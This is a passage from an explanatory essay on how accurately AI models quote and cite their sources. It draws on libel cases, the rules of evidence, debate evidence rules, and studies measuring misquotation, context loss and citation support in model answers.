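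Justice Byron White, joined by Antonin Scalia, wanted a stricter rule than the majority's. He argued that a reporter who knowingly attributes to someone words he didn't say has already published a knowing falsehood. Under the majority's test, White objected, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." He would have left the question of harm to a different part of libel law. If Malcolm had invented a remark about wearing contact lenses, the quotation would be a knowing falsehood, but a judge could still dismiss the suit because wearing them harms nobody's reputation.

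White has the better argument for language models. The majority was lenient mostly because speech is hard to turn into print, and a model quoting a document has no speech to transcribe. White pointed out that a writer who can't remember the exact words can report them without quotation marks, and that a writer with a tape has no excuse for misquoting. A model with the document in its prompt is like the writer with the tape, and a model working from memory can paraphrase. It is therefore reasonable to require exact wording from a model, and then to use the *Masson* test to judge how serious a mistake is.

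### Comparing the words by computer

The simplest check is an exact match, which searches the source for the quotation character by character. It rejects many faithful quotations, because a straight apostrophe doesn't match a curly one and a PDF may break a word across two lines.

A normalized match removes such differences from both texts before comparing them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, used one to check quotations from clinical guidelines in AI-written medical answers. Their program converts both texts to lower case, makes quotation marks and dashes uniform, collapses repeated spaces, and deletes reference markers and bullets. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 44.8% of quotations matched exactly and another 23.9% matched after normalizing, so an exact check alone would have greatly overstated how often the model misquotes. Normalizing can also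 remove differences that matter. For example, a program that ignores hyphens treats "re-sign" and "resign" as the same word.

A third kind of check permits ellipses. The program splits the quotation at the dots and looks for each fragment in the source, in the original order. Zhang and colleagues ignore fragments shorter than ten characters and require at least two longer ones. "The drug did … reduce deaths" passes, because its fragments have 12 and 13 characters. "The drug did … greatly … reduce deaths" would also pass, because the program ignores the short invented word. This weakness can't have affected their results much, since quotations that passed only because of this rule made up at most 2.1% of the total for 13 of the 14 models, and 7.3% for the other. A program meant for debate evidence would have to reject them all, and one meant for legal briefs could show the reader the omitted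 words.

A fuzzy match gives a score for similarity instead of a yes or no. The score that Topaz and colleagues used for titles counts characters. Another common version counts words:

similarity = 1 − (edits / words in the source text)

The number of edits is the fewest words you would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Deleting "not" from "The drug did not reduce deaths" is one edit in six words, so the score is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The table compares four versions of that sentence. Capitals and punctuation don't affect the fuzzy scores.

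| Quotation | Exact | Normalized | Ellipses permitted | Fuzzy score | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the drug did not reduce deaths" | Fails | Passes | Passes | 100% | Intact |
| "The drug did reduce deaths." | Fails | Fails | Fails | 83% | Reversed |
| "The drug did … reduce deaths." | Fails | Fails | Passes | 83% | Reversed |
| "The medicine did not lower mortality." | Fails | Fails | Fails | 50% | Intact |

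No passing score would sort these correctly by meaning, because the reversed finding scores higher than the accurate paraphrase. The paraphrase is still a misquotation, and its unbracketed new words would count as distortion under the NSDA's rule. The score also depends on how much the writer quotes. The full passage about the drug has 19 words, so deleting "not" leaves a score of 95%. A checker with a passing score of 90% would reject the reversed sentence by itself but accept it as part of the longer quotation. Thomas's sentence in *Henderson* has 33 words, and dropping seven gives 79%, which is lower than the score for reversing the drug trial's result.

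Fuzzy matching is more useful for finding the passage that a faulty quotation came from. A program can then display both versions with the differences marked, and a person or a model judge can decide whether the change is material. The judge needs to see the surrounding words too, because "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence but adds little in "whether or not".

### How often models misquote

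In *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants* (2025), BBC journalists reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news. Of the quotations the assistants credited to BBC articles, 13% were altered or absent from the article. This figure combines misquotation with invention, and the products tested have since been replaced. A larger audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, but that figure also includes problems other than misquotation, such as poor sourcing and missing context.

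Checking a news quotation against the article shows only whether the assistant copied the reporter correctly. The reporter may already have edited the speaker's words, as *Masson* allows, and only a recording would show whether that happened.

A later test used scientific articles and had much better results. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three AI tools the PDFs of 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Each tool had to fill in a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and its page number. A script then looked for every quotation, first on the stated page and then in the whole article. It extracted the text of each PDF in three ways and ignored hyphenation, line numbers and spacing, so that formatting or extraction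 problems wouldn't count as misquotations.

OpenAI's Codex supplied 100 quotations and Anthropic's Claude Code supplied 101, all word for word. Codex also got every page number right, and Claude Code got three wrong. Google's NotebookLM, which answers only from documents the user uploads, supplied 101 quotations, of which 94 were exact and seven had words dropped or changed without any mark. Only 42 of the 94 exact quotations were on the page NotebookLM gave, even though the script accepted either the PDF's page number or the journal's.

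With about 100 quotations per tool, a tool with a perfect score could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%. The task was easier than answering questions about the news, since each tool had the right documents from the start and needed only one quotation from each. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, which can run programs to search and copy text. This ability may explain some of their advantage over NotebookLM, but the test did not isolate its effect. The count of seven doesn't distinguish harmless changes from material ones.

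The same tools then wrote a literature review, and Al Kalbani and colleagues had an expert check the quotations by hand. Codex used no quotations. NotebookLM used two and got both wrong. One had the wrong page number, and the other was credited to a published article that did not contain it. That sentence appeared word for word in a referee's comment on the article's manuscript, so a web search would have found it and a careless checker might have passed it. Claude quoted extensively, and every quotation the expert checked was accurate, but the expert checked only two of its ten sections.

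A script could test every quotation in the database because each had its own cell next to the article and page. In the review, the expert first had to find each quotation in the prose. Al Kalbani and colleagues suggest that researchers who want a written synthesis also ask for a database.

They also cite work by Abdulhai and others (2026) in which AI tools changed the meaning of texts they had been asked only to correct for grammar. Even Masson's strict rule would have let a journalist correct a speaker's grammar. That exception is risky for a model, which may change the meaning as well, so it is safer to have a program copy the sentence with its mistakes.

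A tool could copy quotations exactly and still misclassify the articles they came from. Of the 102 articles, 84 mentioned the Spanish plume only in passing. Claude wrongly classified 40% of those as discussing it in substance, NotebookLM 77%, and Codex 79%, even though Codex had copied 100 quotations perfectly.

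## Exact quotations that mislead out of context

Suppose a 70-year-old patient asks a chatbot about the invented drug, and the chatbot quotes the trial report: "It shortened hospital stays by two days." The quoted words are exact, but the original sentence continues "but only in patients under 60", so the trial found no such benefit for patients that age.

This quotation passes every string match described above. Its seven words appear in the source as one unbroken run, with no formatting to normalize or ellipsis to examine, and these methods ignore the words on either side. The fact-checking system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) discards any quotation that isn't a continuous span of at least two words and eight characters, but this one satisfies that rule too. Requiring quotations to be whole sentences would catch the problem here, though not if the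 report had put the limit in a separate sentence, such as "This was true only of patients under 60."

### Context in the debate rules

Under the American Forensics Association's code, leaving out the age limit is distortion, both as "quoting out of context" and as an omission of "salient information". But the AFA also presumes that evidence is ethical, and on a strict reading that presumption would apply here. The missing words, "but only in patients under 60", come after the quotation ends, so they aren't an internal omission, and they narrow the finding without directly contradicting it. An opponent would therefore have to show that the age limit was salient, which is easy in this case but could be difficult with a subtler qualification.

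The adjacent-text test works better when an author states a view in order to reject it. Suppose the report also contained the sentences "Many doctors believed that the drug saves lives. Our results do not support them." A debater could quote "the drug saves lives" word for word, but the next sentence would contradict it.

The National Speech & Debate Association has a separate rule against presenting a "straw argument" as the author's own position. It defines a straw argument as a position that an author introduces to refute, discredit or characterize it. A debater may still use the argument after acknowledging what it is. Eagan, in *Evidence and Debate*, warns fellow coaches that a sentence that supports a debater's position may only be the author's description of the opposing view.

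A debater who uses a straw argument loses the round but isn't disqualified, as they would be for distortion. Opponents also can't stop the round with a formal allegation, which the NSDA reserves for distortion, non-existent evidence and "clipping" (claiming to have read all the highlighted text while skipping some of it). They have to object to the straw argument as they would make any other point in the round.

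Read literally, the NSDA's distortion rule covers only added or deleted words. If a debater prints the whole passage about the drug but reads aloud only the part about the two days saved, the printed text is intact, so there is no distortion. There is no straw argument either, because the claim the debater read is the report's real position. A card that ends at "days" is harder to classify. An opponent could call the missing words deleted, but every card has to end somewhere. The rules tell debaters to interpret evidence in good faith, but they set no specific penalty for quoting an author's real view without its limits.

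In debate, a debater can satisfy a request for the original source by handing over the page with the evidence and the pages before and after it. The opponent can then use those pages to argue that the quotation misleads.

NCFCA has the widest definition of distortion. It requires surrounding context on the card, and it also counts a partial quotation as distortion if it no longer fits the author's position "throughout the entire article" and the debater doesn't make that clear. This definition suits language models best, because a single comparison with the article covers both the omitted age limit and the quoted view that the author rejects.

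### A preacher's hypothetical boast

In March 2007 the ABC news program *20/20* quoted a pastor, Frederick Price, out of context in a report on wealthy preachers. The correspondent, John Stossel, said that Price "boasts", and the report cut to a film of Price preaching: "I live in a 25-room mansion. I have my own $6 million yacht." Price went on to list a private jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars. He was speaking as a hypothetical man who was rich and spiritually unfulfilled. Price complained, and in May ABC broadcast a retraction and apologized for using the quotation out of context. Price sued for defamation.

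The trial court dismissed the suit under a California law that lets judges end weak cases about public speech early. It compared the possessions in the clip with the ones Price had and concluded that the clip was "substantially true". Price had a $4.6 million house and a Rolls-Royce, flew in his church's jet, and often spoke publicly about his prosperity.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. *Price v. Stossel* (Schroeder, 2010) explains that the trial court had made the wrong comparison. It had relied on a California case in which a website called one candidate a "Dead Beat Dad" and another a drunk. Those were the website's own assertions, so the California court compared them with facts the candidates admitted. A quotation also makes a claim about what someone said, so under *Masson* the trial court should have compared the clip ABC broadcast with Price's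 words in the context of the sermon. The clip presented Price as talking about himself, when in the sermon he was telling a story about someone else.

Price's actual wealth didn't settle the question because a quotation also conveys the speaker's attitude, as the Supreme Court noted in *Masson*. Audiences give a quotation more weight than a reporter's description, and Schroeder thought this especially relevant to television, where viewers see and hear the person speak.

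The court held only that Price could probably prove the clip false. It did not decide whether ABC had acted with the necessary intent or caused any harm, and it upheld the dismissal of Price's separate claims that the program had implied he was dishonest or a criminal.

A program that checks whether a quoted statement is true would repeat the trial court's mistake. It might find another sermon in which Price did boast, but that would justify quoting only the other sermon.

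### The rule of completeness

The usual remedy for a misleading excerpt at trial is to add the missing words. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 106, when one side introduces all or part of a statement, the other side may require the introduction of any other part, or any other statement, "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". One reason the drafters gave for the rule in their 1972 notes, quoted in the Illinois Rules of Evidence's *Rule 106. Remainder of or Related Writings or Recorded Statements*, was "the misleading impression created by taking matters out of context".

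Until December 2023, a side that misled the jury by quoting part of a statement could sometimes keep the rest out. The official note on the amendment that changed this, reprinted in *Evidence* (Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, 2023), gives the example of a murder defendant who admits he owned the murder weapon but adds, in the same statement, that he sold it months before the murder. If prosecutors introduce only the first half, jurors will think he admitted owning it at the time of the crime. If the defense then offered the rest, prosecutors could object that it was hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it states, which courts generally exclude. Some courts upheld this objection, while others held that a party who creates a false impression gives up the right to object.

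The amendment adopts the second view. It also extends the rule from written and recorded statements to all statements, including unrecorded conversations. The Supreme Court of the United States (2023) sent the amendment to Congress with a report from the drafting committee, which had discussed the change for five years. In the report, the committee appeals to "simple notions of fairness".

The amended rule lets a party add words only if they correct a false impression of the statement already introduced. Contradicting that statement isn't enough. For example, if a suspect denies a crime and later confesses, introducing the confession doesn't by itself entitle the defense to introduce the denial, because the jury has not misunderstood the confession.

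By this standard, the age limit belongs with the quotation about hospital stays, because it changes what the trial found about them. The sentence about deaths belongs there too if a lawyer presents the quotation as the trial's overall result, but the lawyer can fairly leave it out to show only that some patients went home sooner. The context a quotation needs depends on the claim it is supposed to prove, so a checker has to examine the quotation and the claim together.

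### How much context is enough

The simplest check would be to read one more sentence on each side of the quotation. This would catch the age limit and the view that the report rejects. It might not catch the *Price* clip, because a preacher can introduce a character and then speak as that character for several minutes. Reading the whole section is safer, and reading the whole document is safest.

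However, more text gives a model judge more chances to make mistakes. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a cited page of a court opinion doesn't support the statement it's cited for. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the errors. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught only 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions, because they accepted pages that discussed the right topic. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but also rejected 34.9% of the valid citations. A quotation taken out of context usually comes from a passage on the right topic, so a judge with this weakness is likely to approve it even with the full document.

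A retraction is a different problem. Suppose the journal withdraws the invented trial report three years later because the data were wrong. A full and fair quotation from the report would still be faithful under the AFA and NCFCA definitions, which compare a quotation with the document it came from. Rule 106 can bring in a separate document, but the retraction would show that the report was unreliable rather than correct a false impression of what it stated. Patients need to know that the report was unreliable, and the best way to find out is to look up whether it has been retracted, since reading more of it would not help.

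Within a single document, a checker can keep adding text until no further text would change the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, apply a similar principle to claims a program has extracted from a longer answer. They treat missing context as a problem only if including it would change the result of a fact-check.

### Counting the verdicts that change

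This principle suggests a way to measure how often quotations mislead. A model judge first decides whether the quotation alone supports the claim, then decides again after reading the surrounding text. Someone might use the quotation "It shortened hospital stays by two days" to support each of the three claims below.

| Claim | Verdict on the quotation alone | Verdict with the rest of the sentence |
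|---|---|---|
| The drug shortened hospital stays for patients in general | Supported | Not supported |
| The drug shortened hospital stays for some patients | Supported | Supported |
| The benefit was limited to patients under 60 | Not supported | Supported |

The verdict changes for the first and last claims, but only the first is a case of quoting out of context. For the last claim, the writer simply quoted too little. A useful measure should therefore count only the support that disappears:

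flip rate = claims that lose support when context is added / claims supported by the quotation alone

If a model judge approves 200 claims from their quotations alone, then finds 14 of them unsupported after reading the full sections, the flip rate is 7%. Some of those changes may be noise, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Running the judge twice on the quotations alone gives an estimate of that noise. If four of the 200 verdicts change from supported to unsupported without any new text, the context probably accounts for about ten of the 14 changes. Adding unrelated text of the same length would show whether extra reading alone makes the judge stricter. A person should then read the cases that flipped.

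No published study appears to have run this test on a model's quotations. In the closest one, Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft took claims from answers by the company's Copilot chatbot and wrote a fuller version of each, adding any context it had lost. One example is "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and wrongly call the claim false. The researchers searched for evidence on both versions of each claim and compared the verdicts.

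The two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the search engine and the program that extracted the claims. Between 6.5% and 8.2% of all claims were supported in the short version but not in the fuller one. Lost context can therefore change a fact-check fairly often. These figures aren't flip rates for quotations, though, because the researchers added the context to the claim instead of the source. They also ran a new search for each version, so some verdicts may have changed because the search results did.

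Zhang and colleagues studied medical answers accompanied by quotations from clinical guidelines, and measured changes in the other direction, from partial to full support. Their judge received only the question, the claim and the quotations. When a claim had only partial support, a model searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence, and 316 of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims gained full support this way. The search didn't revisit claims that already had full support, so a quotation that left out an important limit would still have passed.

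They did count claims that dropped a limit stated in the quotation, such as applying advice for diabetic patients to everyone. Their figures for all 14 models add up to 115 such claims out of 7,049, or 1.6%. The true number may be higher, since the judge couldn't notice a limit that the model had left out of the quotation.

Research on news headlines also leaves out exact quotations that mislead. For *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, Song, Song and colleagues (2023) collected Korean headlines with quotations that changed the speaker's meaning. In one article, a financial expert warned that the country might end up like Greece if it didn't maintain its fiscal health. The headline quoted the expert as saying that a Greek-style debt crisis was on the horizon. The researchers excluded headline quotations that appeared word for word in the article because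 a string match could deal with those, but a string match can't show that the words kept their meaning. The 1,600 examples in the dataset therefore include no exact quotations out of context.

### Words credited to the wrong speaker

Court opinions make it easy to attribute a view to the wrong person. A judge typically summarizes each side's arguments before deciding the case, and a judge who disagrees with the decision may add a dissent. An exact quotation from one of those arguments or from a dissent can still misstate the law. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found that AI tools for legal research sometimes confused a litigant's arguments with the court's own statements. Those tools are now old, but a more recent study of French court decisions found a similar problem.

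*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) describes a system meant to detect laws that a court had applied but not named. The researchers examined 66 of its false matches. In 37 of them, the law's language was present but the court hadn't applied the law, often because the words came from a party's claim or a contract clause. Human annotators had disagreed about 28 of those 37, so the distinction can be hard for people too.

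Of the tests of legal citation checkers, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) comes closest to testing for lost qualifiers. It uses altered excerpts from real briefs and includes a category for misrepresented court decisions. In one example, "These rules" was changed to "Any private policies", which makes the decision sound much broader. GPT-5, with access to legal databases, caught 83.2% of the misrepresentations but also raised many false alarms. Its overall scores for all kinds of error imply that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. The benchmark has no separate category for exact quotations out of context or for dissents presented as the court's decision, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often models present dissents this way.

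Some fact-checking systems now include a separate check on who said what. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a claim containing a phrase such as "said" or "according to" triggers a second model call to check whether the evidence establishes who made the statement, what they said and when. If it doesn't, the system can withhold its verdict. The system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* uses a model as an auditor, which must report on the scope of the evidence and confirm that it has checked the context. This is a sensible addition to a string match, though the confirmation is only as reliable as the model that gives it.

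Both checks also depend on the text the model receives. If a system retrieved only the broadcast clip of Price's sermon, the speaker and the words would be correct, but nothing in the clip would show that Price was playing a character.

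## Claims that go further than their source

A quotation can be exact, complete and in context and still not establish the claim beside it. Suppose someone prints the whole passage about the invented drug, including the age limit, under the heading "The drug saves hospitals money". The quotation would pass every check described so far, but it doesn't support the heading because the passage doesn't mention money.

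### Overstated tags, cases and paraphrases

Debaters call this "powertagging". Ethos Debate's coaching article *what makes a good tag* uses the word for a tag that states the argument a debater wants to make instead of what the quotation states. According to the article, the debater could probably have reasoned from the quotation to the tag. The fault is in presenting that conclusion as the source's own. Another Ethos Debate article, *good tagging comes from the card*, discusses a tag claiming that a renewable energy policy makes money. The card was about the economic benefits of one proposed train line, and didn't even show that the line would cover its own costs.

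Debaters can avoid this fault by separating the source's finding from their own inference. Under the NSDA manual, a debater may accept a philosopher's arguments but say they justify a different conclusion, as long as the debater makes clear that the analysis is their own. By the same reasoning, "The trial found shorter stays, and I think that would save money" is a fair use of the drug trial.

In law, the equivalent is citing a case for a proposition it doesn't hold. A holding is the legal point that a court settled in order to decide the case. Suppose a court rules that a landlord must repair a broken heater in winter. A brief that cites the decision for a duty to repair every fault in the building goes beyond the holding, even if it quotes the opinion perfectly. (The misstated decisions in *Fletcher* included a cruder error, a reversal of the outcome.)

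A paraphrase can go too far by dropping a condition, as in "The trial found that the drug shortens hospital stays" when the trial found this only under certain conditions. A string match can't catch this. The National Speech & Debate Association's rule 7.1.D holds a debater who paraphrases to "the same standard of citation and accuracy" as one who reads the entire text aloud. A paraphrase must restate one specific portion of the source. Debaters may summarize a whole book or study only for information that is widely considered common knowledge. For example, they can refer to social contract theory without a source, but they need evidence to refer to "John Locke's Social Contract."

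A paraphrase also counts as non-existent evidence unless the debater highlights the lines or section it restates. The penalty for inaccurately paraphrasing highlighted lines is less clear, because the definition of distortion refers only to words added to or deleted from the evidence. The American Forensics Association's ban on omitting "salient information" directly covers that case, since it applies to paraphrases as well as quotations.

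The highlighting rule would be hard for chatbots to follow, because they mostly paraphrase and often cite a whole document. It would also help their readers a great deal. Readers could compare one sentence with a few marked lines instead of searching an article for support.

Models drop conditions when they summarize research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared scientific abstracts with summaries by models that have since been superseded. One abstract stated that its findings had implications for government communicators. Claude 2's summary turned this into advice that communicators "should consider" more formal designs. Asking for accuracy made overgeneralized conclusions more likely than a simple prompt did (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The paper describes such summaries as "about twice as likely"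 to overgeneralize, which slightly overstates the figure. If half the summaries had overgeneralized under the simple prompt, an odds ratio of 1.90 would raise the share to about 66%, while doubling would raise it to 100%.

### Degrees of support

A yes-or-no verdict treats a claim with one unsupported detail the same as a claim with no support. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues therefore had their model judge choose among four verdicts. Support is full if the quotations establish every point in the claim, partial if they establish only some, and absent if they establish none. A claim is contradicted if the quotations conflict with any of its points, even if they support others. The table applies these definitions to the full passage about the drug.

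| Claim | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In patients under 60, the drug shortened hospital stays by two days | Full | The passage states every point |
| The drug shortened hospital stays by two days | Partial | The claim drops the age limit |
| In patients under 60, the drug shortened stays and cut hospital bills | Partial | The passage doesn't mention bills |
| The drug saves hospitals money | Absent | A shorter stay is related to cost but doesn't establish a saving |
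| In patients under 60, the drug shortened stays and reduced deaths | Contradicted | The passage states that it did not reduce deaths |

The claim without the age limit received a partial verdict because it overstates a point in the passage, and the claim about bills received one because it adds a point the passage doesn't address.

Researchers make these mistakes too. In *MMLONGCITE*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 28 models cite images, video frames and text in long documents. They write that switching on step-by-step reasoning in one model, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, "consistently boosts answer correctness and citation precision". In their results, correctness rose in all four groups of tasks, but precision rose in two and fell in the other two. A judge following the four-verdict rules should call their sentence contradicted, even though the claim about correctness is right.

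### Citation recall and precision

Verdicts on single claims have to be combined into a score for a whole answer or system. Most researchers use two measures from Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, who introduced a benchmark called ALCE. Citation recall measures how much of the answer has full support:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations, taken together / all statements

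Citation precision measures how many of the citations contribute something:

citation precision = citations that count / all citations

Gao and colleagues treated each sentence as a statement and used a model trained to decide whether one text establishes another. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge.

The two benchmarks have different rules for which citations count. Both require that a statement's citations fully support it when taken together. ALCE then rejects a citation only if it doesn't support the statement by itself and the others are enough without it. Zhou and colleagues reject a citation whenever the others are enough without it. The table applies both rules to the statement "The drug shortened hospital stays in patients under 60 but did not reduce deaths", using invented sources.

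| Citations | Precision in ALCE | Precision in MMLongCite |
|---|---|---|
| The trial report and a medical guideline, each of which states both findings | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| The trial report and an article about the drug's price | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| One article that covers only hospital stays and another that covers only deaths | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

In the top row, removing either source leaves the statement fully supported by the other, so under the strict rule neither is necessary. A writer who adds a second good source therefore lowers precision from 100% to zero. The combined score suffers just as much:

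F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

If every statement in an answer had two sources that each supported it fully, recall would be 100%, but precision and F1 would both be zero. Gao and colleagues chose the looser rule because people often cite redundant sources for credibility, and readers may want several for an important claim such as medical advice. Their rule is better for most readers, but under it two websites reprinting the same press release count as two useful citations. Because the two benchmarks use the same names for different measures, a reader can't compare their scores without checking the definitions.

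Neither measure shows whether an answer is good. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so they also scored correctness and fluency. Under ALCE, every sentence also needs a citation, even one that makes no factual claim, such as "I'm happy to help".

A finer version of recall scores each claim separately. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), the ALiiCE benchmark uses the grammar of each sentence to split it into individual claims before checking them. A sentence with four claims, three of them supported, would then score 75% instead of zero.

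### Fourteen models and four medical guidelines

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a clinician could verify an AI-written answer on the spot, from the quotations alone. They used four American guidelines, on cardiovascular disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A model wrote 222 questions, three about each of 74 subsections. Some asked for a fact, some described a patient, and some asked how to discuss the options with a patient.

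Zhang and colleagues had one model choose relevant guideline sections for each question, then gave the same sections to all 14 models they tested. Differences between the models therefore don't come from searching. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a short, word-for-word quotation to every claim.

In the evaluation, a program split the answers into sentences, and a model discarded those that made no checkable clinical claim. For each remaining sentence, the program looked for a citation and compared its quotation with the guideline, allowing for harmless formatting differences and ellipses. The judge then gave one of the four verdicts. It could use the question for context, such as the patient's age, but only the accurate quotations as evidence.

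The last step was a search for missing evidence, limited to claims that had only partial support because they added something to the quotation. The program checked that the text the search returned was in the guideline. Each percentage in the table is a share of all the claims that model made.

| Stage | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 658 | 568 | 536 | 345 |
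| With a citation | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 74.8% |
| With an accurate quotation | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 56.5% |
| With at least partial support | 97.7% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 47.0% |
| With full support | 37.1% | 78.3% | 75.6% | 24.9% |
| With full support after the search | 85.1% | 92.8% | 92.7% | 38.6% |

GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support of the 14 models, and GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest, 13.2%. Many claims from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other small models failed because they had no citation or misquoted the guidelines. The other 11 models attached an accurate quotation to at least 90% of their claims, and most of their claims that fell short of full support were partially supported.

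Claude Opus 5 is the clearest case. Of its 658 claims, 645 had an accurate quotation, and only two of those had no support. But just 244 had full support. The search recovered another 316, bringing the total to 560. Of the remaining 98, 13 had no accurate quotation, 54 overstated a point in the quotation, and 31 added a point for which the researchers had no further evidence.

Most of the shortfall therefore came from quotations that covered only part of the claim. Claude claimed, for example, that a clinician should tell a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from week 12 of pregnancy to help prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous complication. The quotation included the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. A clinician would have to open the guideline to confirm the starting week, which is inconvenient, and the problem is more serious if the guideline gives a different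 one. But the gap in the quotation doesn't mean that Claude made the week up.

The 85.1% deserves more caution than the 37.1%. The same model that looked for the missing evidence also decided whether it was enough, and the program confirmed only that the words appeared in the guideline. The published instructions asked for text that supports the whole claim, but Zhang and colleagues' description of the method mentions only the missing part. The 37.1% has a problem too. Every model was run three times, and the main results come from the first run, which was Claude's worst. Claude scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, averaging 41.2%. GPT-5-mini averaged 79.9% and GPT-5.4 averaged 78.4%.

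Some of the gap came from the instructions, which asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage". When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage supporting "EVERY point the claim makes", quotations became 27% longer on average. Full support reached 88.6% for GPT-5-mini and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, but only 54.0% for Claude Opus 5. Developers can therefore get much better evidence from most models by asking for it.

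These conditions were favorable, since the questions came from the guidelines and the models were given the relevant text. A deployed system also has to find its sources. A fully supported claim can still be bad medical advice, because a guideline can be out of date.

### Long sentences and strict judges

Each claim in this study was a whole sentence, and one unsupported detail kept it from counting as fully supported. This puts long sentences at a disadvantage. If each point in a sentence had an independent 90% chance of being supported, a sentence with five points would be fully supported only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

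Sentence length varied greatly between models. The table gives the number of claims with an accurate quotation and the share of those that were fully supported.

| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% of 108 | 80.9% of 340 | 81.0% of 195 |
| 25 to 34 words | 42.6% of 202 | 75.2% of 161 | 76.4% of 178 |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% of 335 | 79.0% of 62 | 72.1% of 154 |

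About half of Claude's claims had at least 35 words, compared with 11% of GPT-5-mini's. The limit of three sentences per answer may have led Claude to put more into each sentence. If Claude had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5-mini, with its own success rate at each length, about 51% of these claims would have been fully supported instead of 37.8%. GPT-5-mini's figure was 79.0%, so sentence length explains roughly a third of the difference. The rest seems to come from how much each model quoted. GPT-5.4 attached slightly more quotations to each claim than Claude did, and its claims were shorter.

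A model can also improve its score by claiming less. An answer that left out when to start the aspirin would have had full support but been less useful to the clinician. Comparing models on full support therefore also requires checking how much their answers cover.

The judge's threshold makes an even larger difference. If partial support were enough, Claude Opus 5 would score 97.7% instead of 37.1%, within about a point of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4. Judges also apply the same four definitions differently. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was one of the 14 models tested, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3 as judges. Among claims with an accurate quotation, DeepSeek, GPT-5-mini and Grok found full support for 37.8%, 38.9% and 29.6% of Claude's claims, and for 79.0%, 77.1% and 65.9% of GPT-5-mini's. Grok was much stricter, but all three judges ranked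 GPT-5-mini first and GPT-5.4 second, so the rankings at the top are more reliable than the percentages.

Two of the researchers also labeled 70 claims by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 91.4% and 88.6% of the claims (kappas of 0.858 and 0.810), and with each other at a kappa of 0.853. When they disagreed with the judge, they were mostly more generous. Neither lowered any of the judge's 30 verdicts of full support, but one raised four of its 30 partial verdicts to full, and the other raised five. This fits the judge's instructions, which were to choose the less generous verdict when it couldn't decide. If the same proportion of the 399 partial verdicts on Claude's claims were too harsh, Claude's rate of full support would be about 45% to 47%. This estimate is rough because the 30 claims came from a small sample that wasn't limited to Claude's answers.

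### When partial support is misrepresentation

A debate judge would probably not penalize the aspirin claim for distortion, because the quotation is exact and so doesn't meet the National Speech & Debate Association's definition. An opponent could still point out that the card doesn't mention 12 weeks, and the judge would weigh this like any other argument. If the debater then produced a guideline page with the starting date, that would show the claim was accurate, though a strict official might object that the debater hadn't highlighted that line, as the paraphrase rule requires. The debate rules partly support Zhang and colleagues' high standard, but as a rule about showing the evidence. The instructions Zhang and colleagues gave their own judge make a similar distinction, describing such an addition as "a coverage gap, not dishonesty".

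A court would be unlikely to sanction a lawyer for it either. American ethics rules forbid lawyers from knowingly making false statements of fact or law to a court, and an accurate statement with an incomplete citation isn't false. The lawyer's omissions in *Precision* were serious because the missing words undermined the government's argument, whereas in most of Claude's partly supported claims the missing words would have helped. Lawyers can also easily avoid the problem by putting a citation in the middle of a sentence, right after the part it supports, and citing something else for the rest, and a chatbot could do the same.

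Overstatements are more serious. Zhang and colleagues' judge sorted them into three kinds. A claim can strengthen a recommendation, for example from "may consider" to "should". It can also widen the group of patients, as the claim without the age limit does, or present an association as a cause. Medical guidelines grade their recommendations partly through such wording, so changing "may" to "should" can mislead a clinician about how good the evidence is. All three could count as distortion under the American Forensics Association code, which prohibits misinterpretation that alters the meaning of evidence.

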